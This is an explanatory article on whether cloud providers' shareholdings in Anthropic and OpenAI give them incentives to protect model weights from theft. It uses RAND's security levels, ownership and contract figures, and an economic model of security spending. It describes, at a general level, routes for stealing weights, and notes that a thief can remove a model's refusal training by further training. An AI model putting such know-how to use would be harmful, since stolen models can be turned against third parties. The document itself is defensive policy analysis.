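# Cloud providers' equity stakes in frontier AI labs and their incentives to prevent theft of model weights

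## Model weights, the companies that host them, and the question of ownership

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. The result is a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT. Both rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host labs' weights, meaning that their data centers store or run them, and each has invested billions of dollars in a lab it hosts. These equity stakes may give the hosts a reason to spend more on preventing theft of the weights, or they may mostly make it unclear who has to demand that protection, pay for it and answer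 for its failure.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains that the weights are worth more to a thief than a lab's other secrets because they are the product of its spending on data, research and, above all, computing. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of developing the model and needs only chips and the model's architecture (the layout of the network). RAND thought it might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

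A stolen copy also comes without most of its safeguards. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense institute RUSI, distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system that results when someone integrates it into something larger. The lab's filters, identity checks and misuse monitoring belong to the system, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't get them. The thief does get the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but can remove it with further training. A theft can therefore hurt people who own no part of the lab or the host, such as the targets of a hostile state that uses the model for hacking. Economists would call such harm an externality. In a policy framework proposed in June, Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorized copying of weights out of a developer's control as a "critical safety incident".

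Stealing a model's weights is different from imitating the model through distillation, in which anyone with an account can send it many questions, collect the answers and train another model on them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that US labs have warned the authorities about sophisticated campaigns of this kind. The imitator still has to pay for training and ends up with an approximation. The lab can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them, although Martindale noted that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop. A thief who has the weights has the model itself, and no one can cut off access to it afterwards. RAND listed distillation as an attack route alongside outright theft, but the defenses against distillation are mostly at the public interface, while those protecting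 the weights are largely in the data center and so involve the host.

### Which layers the host controls

When a lab rents machines in a cloud, the two companies each hold part of the defense. The usual split looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Usual controller | What a thief might do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and guards | Host | Walk in and attach a device to a machine |
| Machines and chips | Host | Read the memory, or tamper with parts before delivery |
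| Software that separates customers | Host | Rent space on the same hardware and break through |
| Technicians and administrators | Host | Bribe or blackmail one of them |
| Accounts and permissions | Lab | Log in with a stolen password |
| Encryption keys | Lab, often in a vault that the host runs | Unlock a stored copy |
| Code that loads and runs the model | Lab | Hide a backdoor in a software package |
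| Researchers and engineers | Lab | Recruit an insider |

Ordinary cloud contracts divide responsibility in much the same way, under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The provider is responsible for the security of the cloud, and the customer for what it puts there, including its passwords, settings and software. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines has to patch its own operating system, while a customer that buys a managed database leaves that job to the provider.

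Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with their hosts may differ, and most of the terms are confidential. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and draws on non-public documents from all five companies. The report does not list security duties among the key terms, though the contracts may still include them. Some of the findings complicate the table. To varying degrees, hosts get access to intellectual property connected with the labs' models, and the partners may place engineers inside each other's companies. Hosts also offer the labs' models on their own platforms, where the host's staff may well run the software that serves the model. That would move a job from the lower half of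 the table to the upper half.

Encryption can lock the host out of a stored copy of the model weights much more easily than out of a copy in use. A lab can encrypt the stored file and keep the key to itself. But to run the model, a chip has to work on the decrypted numbers, and the chip sits in a machine that the host operates.

Hosts probably have a growing role in protecting model weights. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected them to increasingly keep weights only in data centers. That would remove some easy targets, but more of the remaining risk would be in data centers that other companies guard.

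RAND listed "additional (less secure) copies" of model weights as a separate attack route, because protecting one copy well does not help if a thief can take another. Security specialists call this a weakest-link problem. If a lab runs the same model at two hosts, the weights are only as secure as they are at the less careful host, regardless of which host owns shares in the lab.

### RAND's security levels and what came after

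RAND's 2024 work also gave the field a common scale for security. Its researchers interviewed some 30 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states. The measures become steadily more physical at higher levels. The list for SL1 includes an ordinary cloud data center. At SL3 the lab's suppliers must match the lab's own security, and SL4 may require changes to how data centers are set up. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

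The scale is still in use in late 2026, and later work has mostly extended it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five parallel levels for know-how. Know-how is spread across documents, code and people's heads, and a data center can do little to contain it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level. The most concrete addition is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for that level written with security staff from labs and data center operators. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would confine the weights to isolated groups of machines, each within a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

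Limiting how fast data can leave the servers works because the weights file is so large. Frontier models are terabytes in size, and at one megabyte per second (an illustrative figure), a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate use. A lab that rents its machines can't change the data center's network itself, so it has to get the host to impose the limit.

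Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep data unreadable to the operator of the machine that processes it. If it worked fully, a lab would have to trust its host much less. RAND made it part of SL4 and found overwhelming agreement among the experts that it was the right next step, but said in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. The chips have improved since then but still fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the machine's central processor, when the AI chip ought to enforce it alone, and that vendors do not promise protection against physical attack. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration of a September 2026 vendor scheme for locking weights to approved hardware used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The FTC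 also found plans for hosts and labs to develop chips together, to the hosts' designs, so a lab that used such a chip to shut out its host would be relying on the host's own engineering.

The labs still seem to be well short of the upper security levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* description of reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, so the exact placing should be treated with caution. But Anthropic had acknowledged shortcomings in its own risk report of August 2026. By Faisal's account, it described the security of its stronger models as not good enough and treated state attackers with novel methods and sophisticated insiders as out of scope for current safeguards.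 Whether "sophisticated insiders" includes hosts' employees is disputed. Anthropic added in the report that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the security standard for such models. Much of the spending still needed on protection would have to go into the hosts' buildings and machines.

### What it means to internalize a loss

Whether a host buys that protection depends partly on who bears the loss if the weights are stolen. A host that bears the loss itself is said to internalize it, and so counts it when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

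Suppose a warehouse stores a dealer's hunting rifles, worth $1 million. A night guard would cost $15,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of losing the whole stock from 3 percent to 1 percent. That saves an average of $20,000 a year, so the guard is worth hiring. But if the contract makes the dealer bear any loss, the warehouse would spend $15,000 and save nothing, so it has little reason to hire a guard unless the dealer pays for one or threatens to leave. If the warehouse owned the rifles, it would bear the loss itself and hire the guard. If it owned a tenth of them, its share of the saving would be $2,000 a year, which gives it some incentive to protect them but not enough to justify the cost of the guard.

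Stolen model weights can also harm people who have no stake in the lab or its cloud provider, so even a provider that owned the lab outright might spend too little on security. A contract or law that requires a provider to pay damages for theft can have the same effect as ownership, making the provider take the loss into account.

### Two answers

Little has been published on how this reasoning applies to cloud companies and AI labs. Two answers seem plausible. Both are inferred from general theory and disclosed facts, and neither comes from a named author.

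On the first answer, a host that owns part of a lab will guard the weights as partly its own. A theft would let a rival or a foreign state use the model without paying for it, which would probably reduce the value of the lab and of the host's stake. The argument is most persuasive for work that a lab cannot easily check. A contract can require guards and cameras, but it is much harder to specify how thoroughly the host should vet a technician or follow up an odd entry in a log. An owner has some reason to do these things without being asked, but how much depends on the size of the stake, how far a theft would reduce the lab's value, and whether the people who set the host's security budget consider its investments. It also depends on what the host would have done anyway, since losing a famous customer's secrets could hurt a cloud company's reputation whether or not it owned shares.

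The second answer is compatible with all of this, but it concerns who makes sure that the work gets done. An ordinary customer states what it needs, pays for it, and complains or leaves if the supplier fails. A lab whose supplier is also a large shareholder may find each of these steps more awkward, especially because, as the FTC staff found, the deals commit labs to spending much of the host's investment on the host's own cloud. Each side may also assume that the other is securing a given layer. After a theft, the lab would have to press its claim against one of its own shareholders.

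RAND's work gives this worry some indirect support. It addresses its recommendations to the labs, although only whoever runs the data center could carry out many of the measures, and it says the roles of the different actors still need to be better defined. Its measures for SL4 also include vetting investors. RAND does not single out cloud companies there, but the measure implies that an investor is a possible route to the weights, whereas under the first answer an investor adds protection.

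## What Amazon, Google and Microsoft own and are owed

How much a cloud provider would lose from a theft depends first on how much of the lab it owns. The exact stakes in Anthropic became public only in November 2026, at its initial public offering (IPO). Before then, court documents had put Google's stake at roughly 14 percent, and in June Fortune (2026) used Amazon's accounts to estimate that Amazon's was in the mid-to-high teens. The figures for OpenAI are older and less precise, and most come from announcements by OpenAI and its partners.

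The table shows the main relationships. Its Anthropic figures come mostly from the final prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026), from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Values are at the offer price of $83 a share.

| | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic | Microsoft in Anthropic | Microsoft in OpenAI |
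|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 14.6% in shares; 23.6% if all its notes became shares | 13.4% | About 0.1% bought in November 2026, perhaps more from before | Roughly 27% in October 2025 |
| Value | $161 billion; about $289 billion with the notes | $147 billion | $1 billion for the November shares | About $135 billion in October 2025 |
| Votes | None | None | None on the November shares | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
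| Money still promised | $15 billion as of June 2026 | Up to $30 billion, before the November purchase | Part of an earlier promise of up to $5 billion may remain | Little: $11.6 billion of $13 billion paid by September 2025 |
| Cloud spending owed to the host | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least about $121.3 billion by July 2033 | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
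| Share of the lab's sales | 44% through all three clouds together | Included in the 44% | Included in the 44% | A capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 |
| Rights to the lab's technology | Resale of Claude; other terms largely confidential | The same | The same | Non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032 |

The Anthropic shares that Amazon and Google hold, and those that Microsoft bought in November, are all Class N. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, these shares have the same claim on Anthropic's value as the Class A shares on sale to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. A cloud provider can therefore sell its shares at the market price, but it doesn't gain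 votes by keeping them. Any influence Amazon and Google have over Anthropic's security must therefore come from something other than voting. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust run by people with no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses the majority of the board.

The lack of votes also makes the relationships harder to follow from outside. Companies usually have to list their principal shareholders and their dealings with related parties. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) points out that Anthropic defines both groups by voting shares, so those sections of its prospectus leave out its largest relationships.

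### Amazon's notes and the 12 percent cap

Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that $8 billion went into convertible notes from 2023 onward and $10 billion into non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on terms agreed in advance. Amazon agreed its terms when Anthropic was worth far less than it is now. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year.

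Amazon had already converted some notes before the IPO. The rest, with a face value of $6.2 billion, could become 1.84 billion shares, which Cape Fear Advisors valued at $152.8 billion at the offer price. Anthropic issued about 293 million of those shares at the IPO. Amazon still holds notes for the other 1.55 billion, and these convert at the end of each quarter if a contractual cap allows. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that haven't converted by the time they fall due.

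Amazon holds 14.6 percent despite a 12 percent cap. This is partly because the cap limits conversion and does not force Amazon to sell shares. But that can't be the full explanation, because Amazon's other shares, excluding those from the notes converted at the IPO, come to 12.4 percent of the shares outstanding. If the contract compared Amazon's whole holding with the shares outstanding, no notes could have converted, yet some did.

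The contract probably uses a total larger than the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, including shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. If Amazon converted as much as the cap allowed, the published figures imply a total of about 16.1 billion shares. The contract could instead exclude some of Amazon's shares from the calculation. Amazon could have waived the cap for the IPO but chose not to.

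Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic, according to the prospectus. For security incentives, that is a better measure of Amazon's stake than 14.6 percent, because the value of the notes depends almost entirely on the share price. The unconverted notes are worth about $128 billion as shares at $83 each, but at most $6.2 billion plus interest as debt. If a theft cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, Amazon would lose about as much on each share it could get from a note as on each share it already held.

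According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and preferred shares together at $238.7 billion at the end of September, before there was a market price. Amazon valued the notes alone at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic, which records them as debt, valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal, since a borrower's credit affects how it values its debts, but neither company has explained the $15.7 billion gap.

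### Why $1.5 trillion doesn't match the share values

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gave Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion. Taking 14.6 percent of that gives about $219 billion for Amazon's shares, far more than the $161 billion in the table.

The two valuations use different share counts. After the IPO, Anthropic had about 13.22 billion shares outstanding, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), citing CNBC, called the higher valuation "fully diluted". It also counts shares that could be issued later, such as those promised to employees, those reserved for acquisitions and those that Amazon's notes could convert into. Cape Fear Advisors included all of these and calculated a total of 18.14 billion shares, worth $1.51 trillion. Amazon's notes account for a little under a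 third of the difference.

Both counts are valid, but a percentage from one shouldn't be applied to a value from the other. On the wider count, Amazon's claim, including its notes, is about 19 percent of Anthropic, and Google's is just under 10 percent.

Some press reports give slightly different percentages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) used the draft prospectus, which assumed a smaller offering at $74 a share. Anthropic then sold more shares at a higher price. The additional shares reduced everyone else's percentage, and the higher price meant that Google's money bought about 120 million shares instead of 135 million.

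### Google and Microsoft as buyers in November

Google had put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the IPO, by Lichtenberg's figures. It invested another $10 billion alongside the IPO, as part of a $26 billion private placement (a sale of shares to chosen investors) in which seven companies that supply Anthropic bought Class N shares at the public price. In March 2026, Google had secured the option to take part.

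Google's stake is also capped, at 14.99 percent. Under the March agreement, if the purchase had taken Google past a contractual ownership threshold, the rest of the $10 billion would have gone into a note instead of shares.

Microsoft bought about 12 million shares for $1 billion in the same placement. It had announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it may own more than those shares. Its stake is still much smaller than Amazon's or Google's, and much smaller than the at least $47.2 billion that Anthropic owes Microsoft for computing.

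Amazon and Google have both promised Anthropic more money, subject to conditions. In June, $15 billion of Amazon's $20 billion facility remained. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the facility opens in steps as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after the listing, which would be in May 2029. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The November purchase seems to have used part of that sum, since the March agreement deducted the price of any shares bought from the remaining funding.

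The conditions known so far concern capacity delivered and revenue earned, not the protection of weights. However, Anthropic redacted large parts of the contracts before publishing them, including the revenue targets and capacity amounts.

### What Anthropic spends and sells through its hosts

Anthropic has committed to spend far more with the cloud providers that have invested in it than they have paid in. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, in both cases "regardless of actual usage". That averages about $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google.

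These sums are modest for companies of that size. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly average equals 1.5 percent of revenue for Amazon, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 4.1 percent for Google's parent, Alphabet. But Amazon values its stake in Anthropic at about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue. The comparison is loose, since the payments recur every year and the stake is a single sum, but it fits the judgment in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) that Amazon's biggest payoff from Anthropic is its stake.

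The stakes have also greatly increased reported profits. Between January and September 2026, Amazon booked gains of $62.9 billion on its holdings in private companies, and Lichtenberg attributes most of that to Anthropic. Alphabet has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its holding.

The hosts also earn from Anthropic's sales. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud marketplace, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. EconoTimes reported that these sales made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024, 47 percent in 2025 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was roughly $33 billion, so marketplace sales came to between $14 billion and $15 billion. Their share was 48 percent in the first half of 2026, so it must have fallen to about 40 percent in the third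 quarter as direct sales grew faster.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. It warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may put their own computing needs or those of other customers ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon's Nova models and Google's Gemini compete with Claude.

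### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI before the current boom, but its stake took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation. The two companies announced then that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. They calculated that percentage by counting all claims on the company, including those of employees and investors that had not yet become shares. It is therefore more comparable to the 19 percent for Amazon's full claim on Anthropic than to the 14.6 percent in the table.

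Microsoft's stake has probably fallen below 27 percent since. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would raise $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If Microsoft held 27 percent before the round and bought no shares in it, its stake would fall to about 23 percent. Later share sales would lower it further, and any purchases by Microsoft would raise it.

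The same round made Amazon an investor in OpenAI as well as one of its cloud providers. Amazon promised to invest $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. At that round's valuation, the full $50 billion would buy about 6 percent of OpenAI, and the first installment a little under 2 percent. OpenAI had agreed in November 2025 to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud, and in February it added $100 billion over eight years. Amazon and Microsoft thus each have a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

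Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft can also use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends by 2030 at the latest, but the companies specified that this earlier limit does not apply to model weights. Microsoft is therefore entitled to use the weights in its own products, whereas an ordinary cloud provider would only store and run them for a customer.

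An April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft's cloud had previously had a privileged position. OpenAI agreed to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The October terms had already ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, though they also committed OpenAI to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. These changes let OpenAI place its models with more hosts.

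### Hosts that own little or nothing

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, citing the amended filing. The minimum sums owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up about 31 percent of that total. Some of the rest pays for chips and leases, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) found that about $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated. But much of it would go to companies with little or no known share in Anthropic.

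| Company | What it provides to Anthropic | Known stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Computing at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | None |
| Akamai | Computing for about $11.6 billion over seven years | None |
| Nscale | Computing, at a yearly cost of about 23 times Nscale's revenue | None |
| Lambda | Computing, $34.9 billion of it dependent on Lambda securing a lease | None |
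| CoreWeave | Computing; neither company's regulatory filings give the size | None |
| Broadcom | Leased chips, for about $125.2 billion in rent over five years | About 0.1% |

"None" in the table means the company did not buy in the November placement and has no publicly reported holding. It could still have a small stake acquired some other way. Broadcom is more a chip supplier than a host, but its leases matter because Anthropic puts leased chips into dedicated facilities, where another company may run the building.

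SpaceX is the most important case. Anthropic rents capacity in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers, according to the May 2026 funding statement published by GIC (2026), a Singaporean fund that invests in Anthropic. At full delivery, the payments would come to about $37 billion a year, more than the yearly averages for Amazon and Google combined. SpaceX would therefore receive money from Anthropic faster than any other host, but it has no known ownership stake that would give it a reason to care about Anthropic's value.

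The arrangement with SpaceX could also be short. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) recounts that in June, SpaceX described payments of $1.25 billion a month and a deal that could be ended on 90 days' notice. By October there were two agreements. The earliest either company could give notice was January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other. A host with such a short commitment may hesitate to rebuild a data center around one customer's security needs unless the customer pays for the work up front.

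In Akamai's deal with Anthropic, the lab receives equity in the cloud provider. In September 2026 Akamai gave Anthropic a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, for stock equal to about 5.38 percent of Akamai's common shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *What the Next Billion Costs* (2026) explains that Anthropic earns this right in stages, the first when it starts paying for computing and the others as it commits to buying more. The warrant gives Anthropic an interest in Akamai's success but does not expose Akamai to losses if someone steals Anthropic's weights.

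Spending commitments show where Anthropic buys computing, but not which models are at which site. Anthropic might keep its most capable models with only some of the hosts in the table. It does offer Claude on the three largest clouds, and in May it called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

OpenAI also uses large hosts that have no significant known stake in it. Oracle agreed in 2025 to supply it with computing reportedly worth $300 billion. CoreWeave, which serves both labs, gave OpenAI $350 million of its shares as part of a contract that year, so here too the lab became a shareholder in its host.

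## How a stake changes what a host gains from preventing theft

Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic, while SpaceX has no known stake in it. A simple model from the economics of accident prevention gives a rough idea of how much that difference should affect what each company spends on security. Applying the model to hosts and AI labs is an inference, not a published finding.

### The best level of spending depends on whose losses count

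Suppose a host spends s dollars a year on preventing theft of a lab's weights. The yearly probability of theft, p(s), falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, since the host presumably starts with the cheapest effective measures. A theft can cause three kinds of loss:

- R is the host's direct loss, which it would suffer even if it owned no shares.
- L is the combined loss to the lab's owners. A host with a stake of α, a fraction between 0 and 1, bears αL of it.
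- H is outside harm, which falls on people who own no part of either company.

The host does best by minimizing the sum of its spending and its expected loss. If the owners of the host and the lab decided together, they would count all of L. A government deciding for everyone would also count H.

| Who decides | Total cost to minimize | Condition for the best s |
|---|---|---|
| The host alone | s + p(s)(R + αL) | −p′(s)(R + αL) = 1 |
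| The owners of host and lab together | s + p(s)(R + L) | −p′(s)(R + L) = 1 |
| Society | s + p(s)(R + L + H) | −p′(s)(R + L + H) = 1 |

Setting the derivative of each total cost to zero gives the last column. p′(s) is the change in the probability of theft from one more dollar of spending. It is negative, so −p′(s) is the reduction in that probability, and multiplying it by the loss in brackets gives the expected saving. Whoever decides should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

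A larger loss in the brackets makes more spending worthwhile, so the host spends the least and society would spend the most. The host's loss is smaller than the owners' by (1 − α)L, a gap that narrows as the host's stake grows and closes if it owns the lab outright. The owners' loss is smaller than society's by H. A stake can't narrow this gap, because H does not depend on who owns the lab.

Differentiating the host's condition shows how strongly its spending responds to a change in its stake:

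ds/dα = L / [p″(s)(R + αL)²]

Here p″(s), which is positive, measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Because of the squared term, shares usually make less difference to a host that already has a lot to lose from a theft. For example, a host that would lose most of its other customers already has a strong reason to prevent theft, so shares in the lab add little to it.

The formula does not apply when the first dollar of extra spending reduces the host's expected loss by less than a dollar (−p′(0)(R + αL) < 1). The host then spends nothing beyond what it already does, and a slightly larger stake would not lead it to spend more.

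Treating a stake as a plain share of the loss works fairly well for Anthropic, because Amazon's and Google's shares in the lab lose value along with the public's. But if nobody discovers a theft, the share price will fall only when the lab starts losing sales, and a host that has sold its shares by then escapes the loss. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the shares sold privately in November carry no lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for some months. Insider trading law should stop a host from selling because it knows of a theft that isn't public, but the host can still sell for other reasons.

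### Would Amazon pay $1 billion for better protection?

An example with some made-up numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a theft would cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, from the $83 offer price to $74.70. Suppose also that Amazon could spend $1 billion a year on a measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft from 20 percent to 15 percent. Assume for now that R is zero and that Amazon holds the only copy of the weights.

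A theft would reduce the value of each of Amazon's 1.94 billion shares by $8.30, or $16.1 billion in all. Avoiding a 5 percent chance of that loss is worth about $800 million a year, which is less than the measure costs, so the measure would not be worthwhile if Amazon held only shares.

Counting the notes reverses the result, because Amazon would also lose about $8.30 on each share it could get from them. Its loss from a theft is then $28.9 billion, and the measure saves it $1.45 billion a year.

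The table repeats the calculation for other shareholders, using the share counts that Lichtenberg and Cape Fear Advisors took from the final prospectus.

| Holder | Shares | Loss from a theft | Yearly saving from Amazon's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, shares only | 1.94 billion | $16.1 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Amazon, with all its notes | 3.48 billion | $28.9 billion | $1.45 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | $14.7 billion | $0.74 billion |
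| Microsoft, November shares only | 12 million | $0.1 billion | $0.005 billion |
| All shares outstanding | 13.22 billion | $109.7 billion | $5.5 billion |

The last row includes Amazon's shares but not its notes. Including the notes would bring the total to about $6.1 billion. The shareholders as a group would therefore gain from the measure even if it cost $5 billion, but Amazon would refuse at that price unless someone else, most obviously the lab, paid it to go ahead.

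Google would save $0.74 billion a year from security work in Amazon's data centers without paying for any of it, which economists call free riding. Amazon and Google together would save $1.54 billion on their shares alone, so it would make sense for them to split the bill, although neither would pay all of it by itself.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. Amazon would need to convert only a little under a third of the notes it still holds for the measure to be worth its cost, but the ownership cap may delay conversion.

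The assumed 10 percent fall is harder to defend, because there is no good evidence on how much a theft would reduce a lab's value. The stolen model might be out of date within a year, which would limit the damage. Or customers might conclude that the lab can't keep anything safe, and the loss could be far more than 10 percent. Counting only its shares, Amazon would find the measure worthwhile if a theft cut their price by more than 12.4 percent. The threshold falls to 6.9 percent if all the notes are counted too, and for the lab's shareholders as a group it is only 1.8 percent.

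The direct loss R could matter as much as the stake. If a theft cost Amazon $3.9 billion on top of the loss on its shares, the measure would pay for itself. A host that stood to lose $20 billion directly would buy the measure even if it owned no part of the lab. But R could be negative if the host's own AI products gained from the lab's trouble.

It also matters whether the cost recurs. Guards and analysts have to be paid every year, but if the $1 billion went into a building that lasted a decade, Amazon's shares alone would justify the cost within two years.

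### How much of the expected loss is worth spending

In practice a host chooses among many security measures, large and small. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a well-known limit on how much is worth spending in total. It models a company deciding how much more to spend on protecting some information, such as a customer list, and makes three assumptions about what the spending achieves. First, information that nobody can steal stays safe at any level of spending. Second, with no extra spending, the chance of a successful attack stays the same. Third, for information that is neither perfectly safe nor certain to be stolen, each extra dollar lowers that chance by less than the one before, though enough money can bring it as close to zero as the company likes.

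These assumptions allow many different curves, and Gordon and Loeb worked out the best spending for two families of them. Written in the notation used above, with v for the chance of theft before any extra spending and a for how productive the spending is, they are:

p(s) = v/(as + 1)ᵇ, where b is at least 1

p(s) = v^(as + 1)

For both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the company would expect without the extra security, and it is often much lower. In the first family with b equal to 1, it is at most 25 percent. At the value of a that gives this maximum, a company with an expected loss of $400,000 should spend $100,000.

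A host would apply the 37 percent limit to its own loss, so if R is zero, its ceiling is proportional to its stake. In the Amazon example, a 20 percent chance of losing $16.1 billion gives an expected loss of $3.2 billion and a ceiling of about $1.2 billion. Counting the notes raises the ceiling to $2.1 billion, and the ceiling for all outstanding shares together is $8.1 billion. The $1 billion measure is below all of these ceilings, yet it would cost Amazon more than it saves if only Amazon's shares are counted. The 37 percent limit therefore doesn't show whether a given measure is worth buying.

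The two families also imply different levels of remaining risk for a partial owner. In the first, with b equal to 1, the risk that remains at the best level of spending is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss the host bears. A host with a 14.6 percent stake and no direct loss would accept 2.6 times the risk that a sole owner would. In the second family, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to the loss itself, and the same host would accept 6.8 times the sole owner's risk. A stake of 23.6 percent would lower these figures to about 2.1 and 4.2. Nobody knows which curve, if either, describes the theft of model weights, so the theory can't be used to estimate how much more protection a host would provide if it owned another tenth of a lab.

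A stake may even have no effect. In a numerical example from the second family, Gordon and Loeb found that a company facing a $400,000 loss should spend nothing extra if the chance of a successful attack was below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. The information is already safe enough at the low end, and so exposed at the high end that the first dollars barely help. Extending the example to a partial owner shows that an owner who bears less than 68 percent of the loss should spend nothing extra, whatever the chance of a successful attack.

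That example matters for model weights because the most capable attackers may be able to defeat any moderate improvement in security. If a host with a 15 percent stake in the lab has to go most of the way from RAND's SL3 to SL5 before theft becomes any harder for a leading state, it might reasonably decide not to start.

The 37 percent limit is weak guidance for protecting weights. It holds for particular curves, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it extended to every smooth curve that met their assumptions. Under looser assumptions, worthwhile spending can approach the whole expected loss. The limit also requires that a company can buy security in small amounts with no new fixed costs, but many measures for the highest security levels can't be bought that way. An isolated building of the kind in the draft SL5 standard, for example, protects nothing when half built. If such a building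 cost $950 million and removed an expected loss of $1 billion, it would be worth building even though it cost 95 percent of that loss.

Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. They noted that this assumption becomes unrealistic for a catastrophic loss and that their model was not meant to cover national assets. A company that dislikes risk should spend more than the model's optimal amount. Anthropic might well be such a company, but Amazon has many other businesses, so a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's shares would be unpleasant but would not threaten its survival.

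### When other hosts hold the same weights

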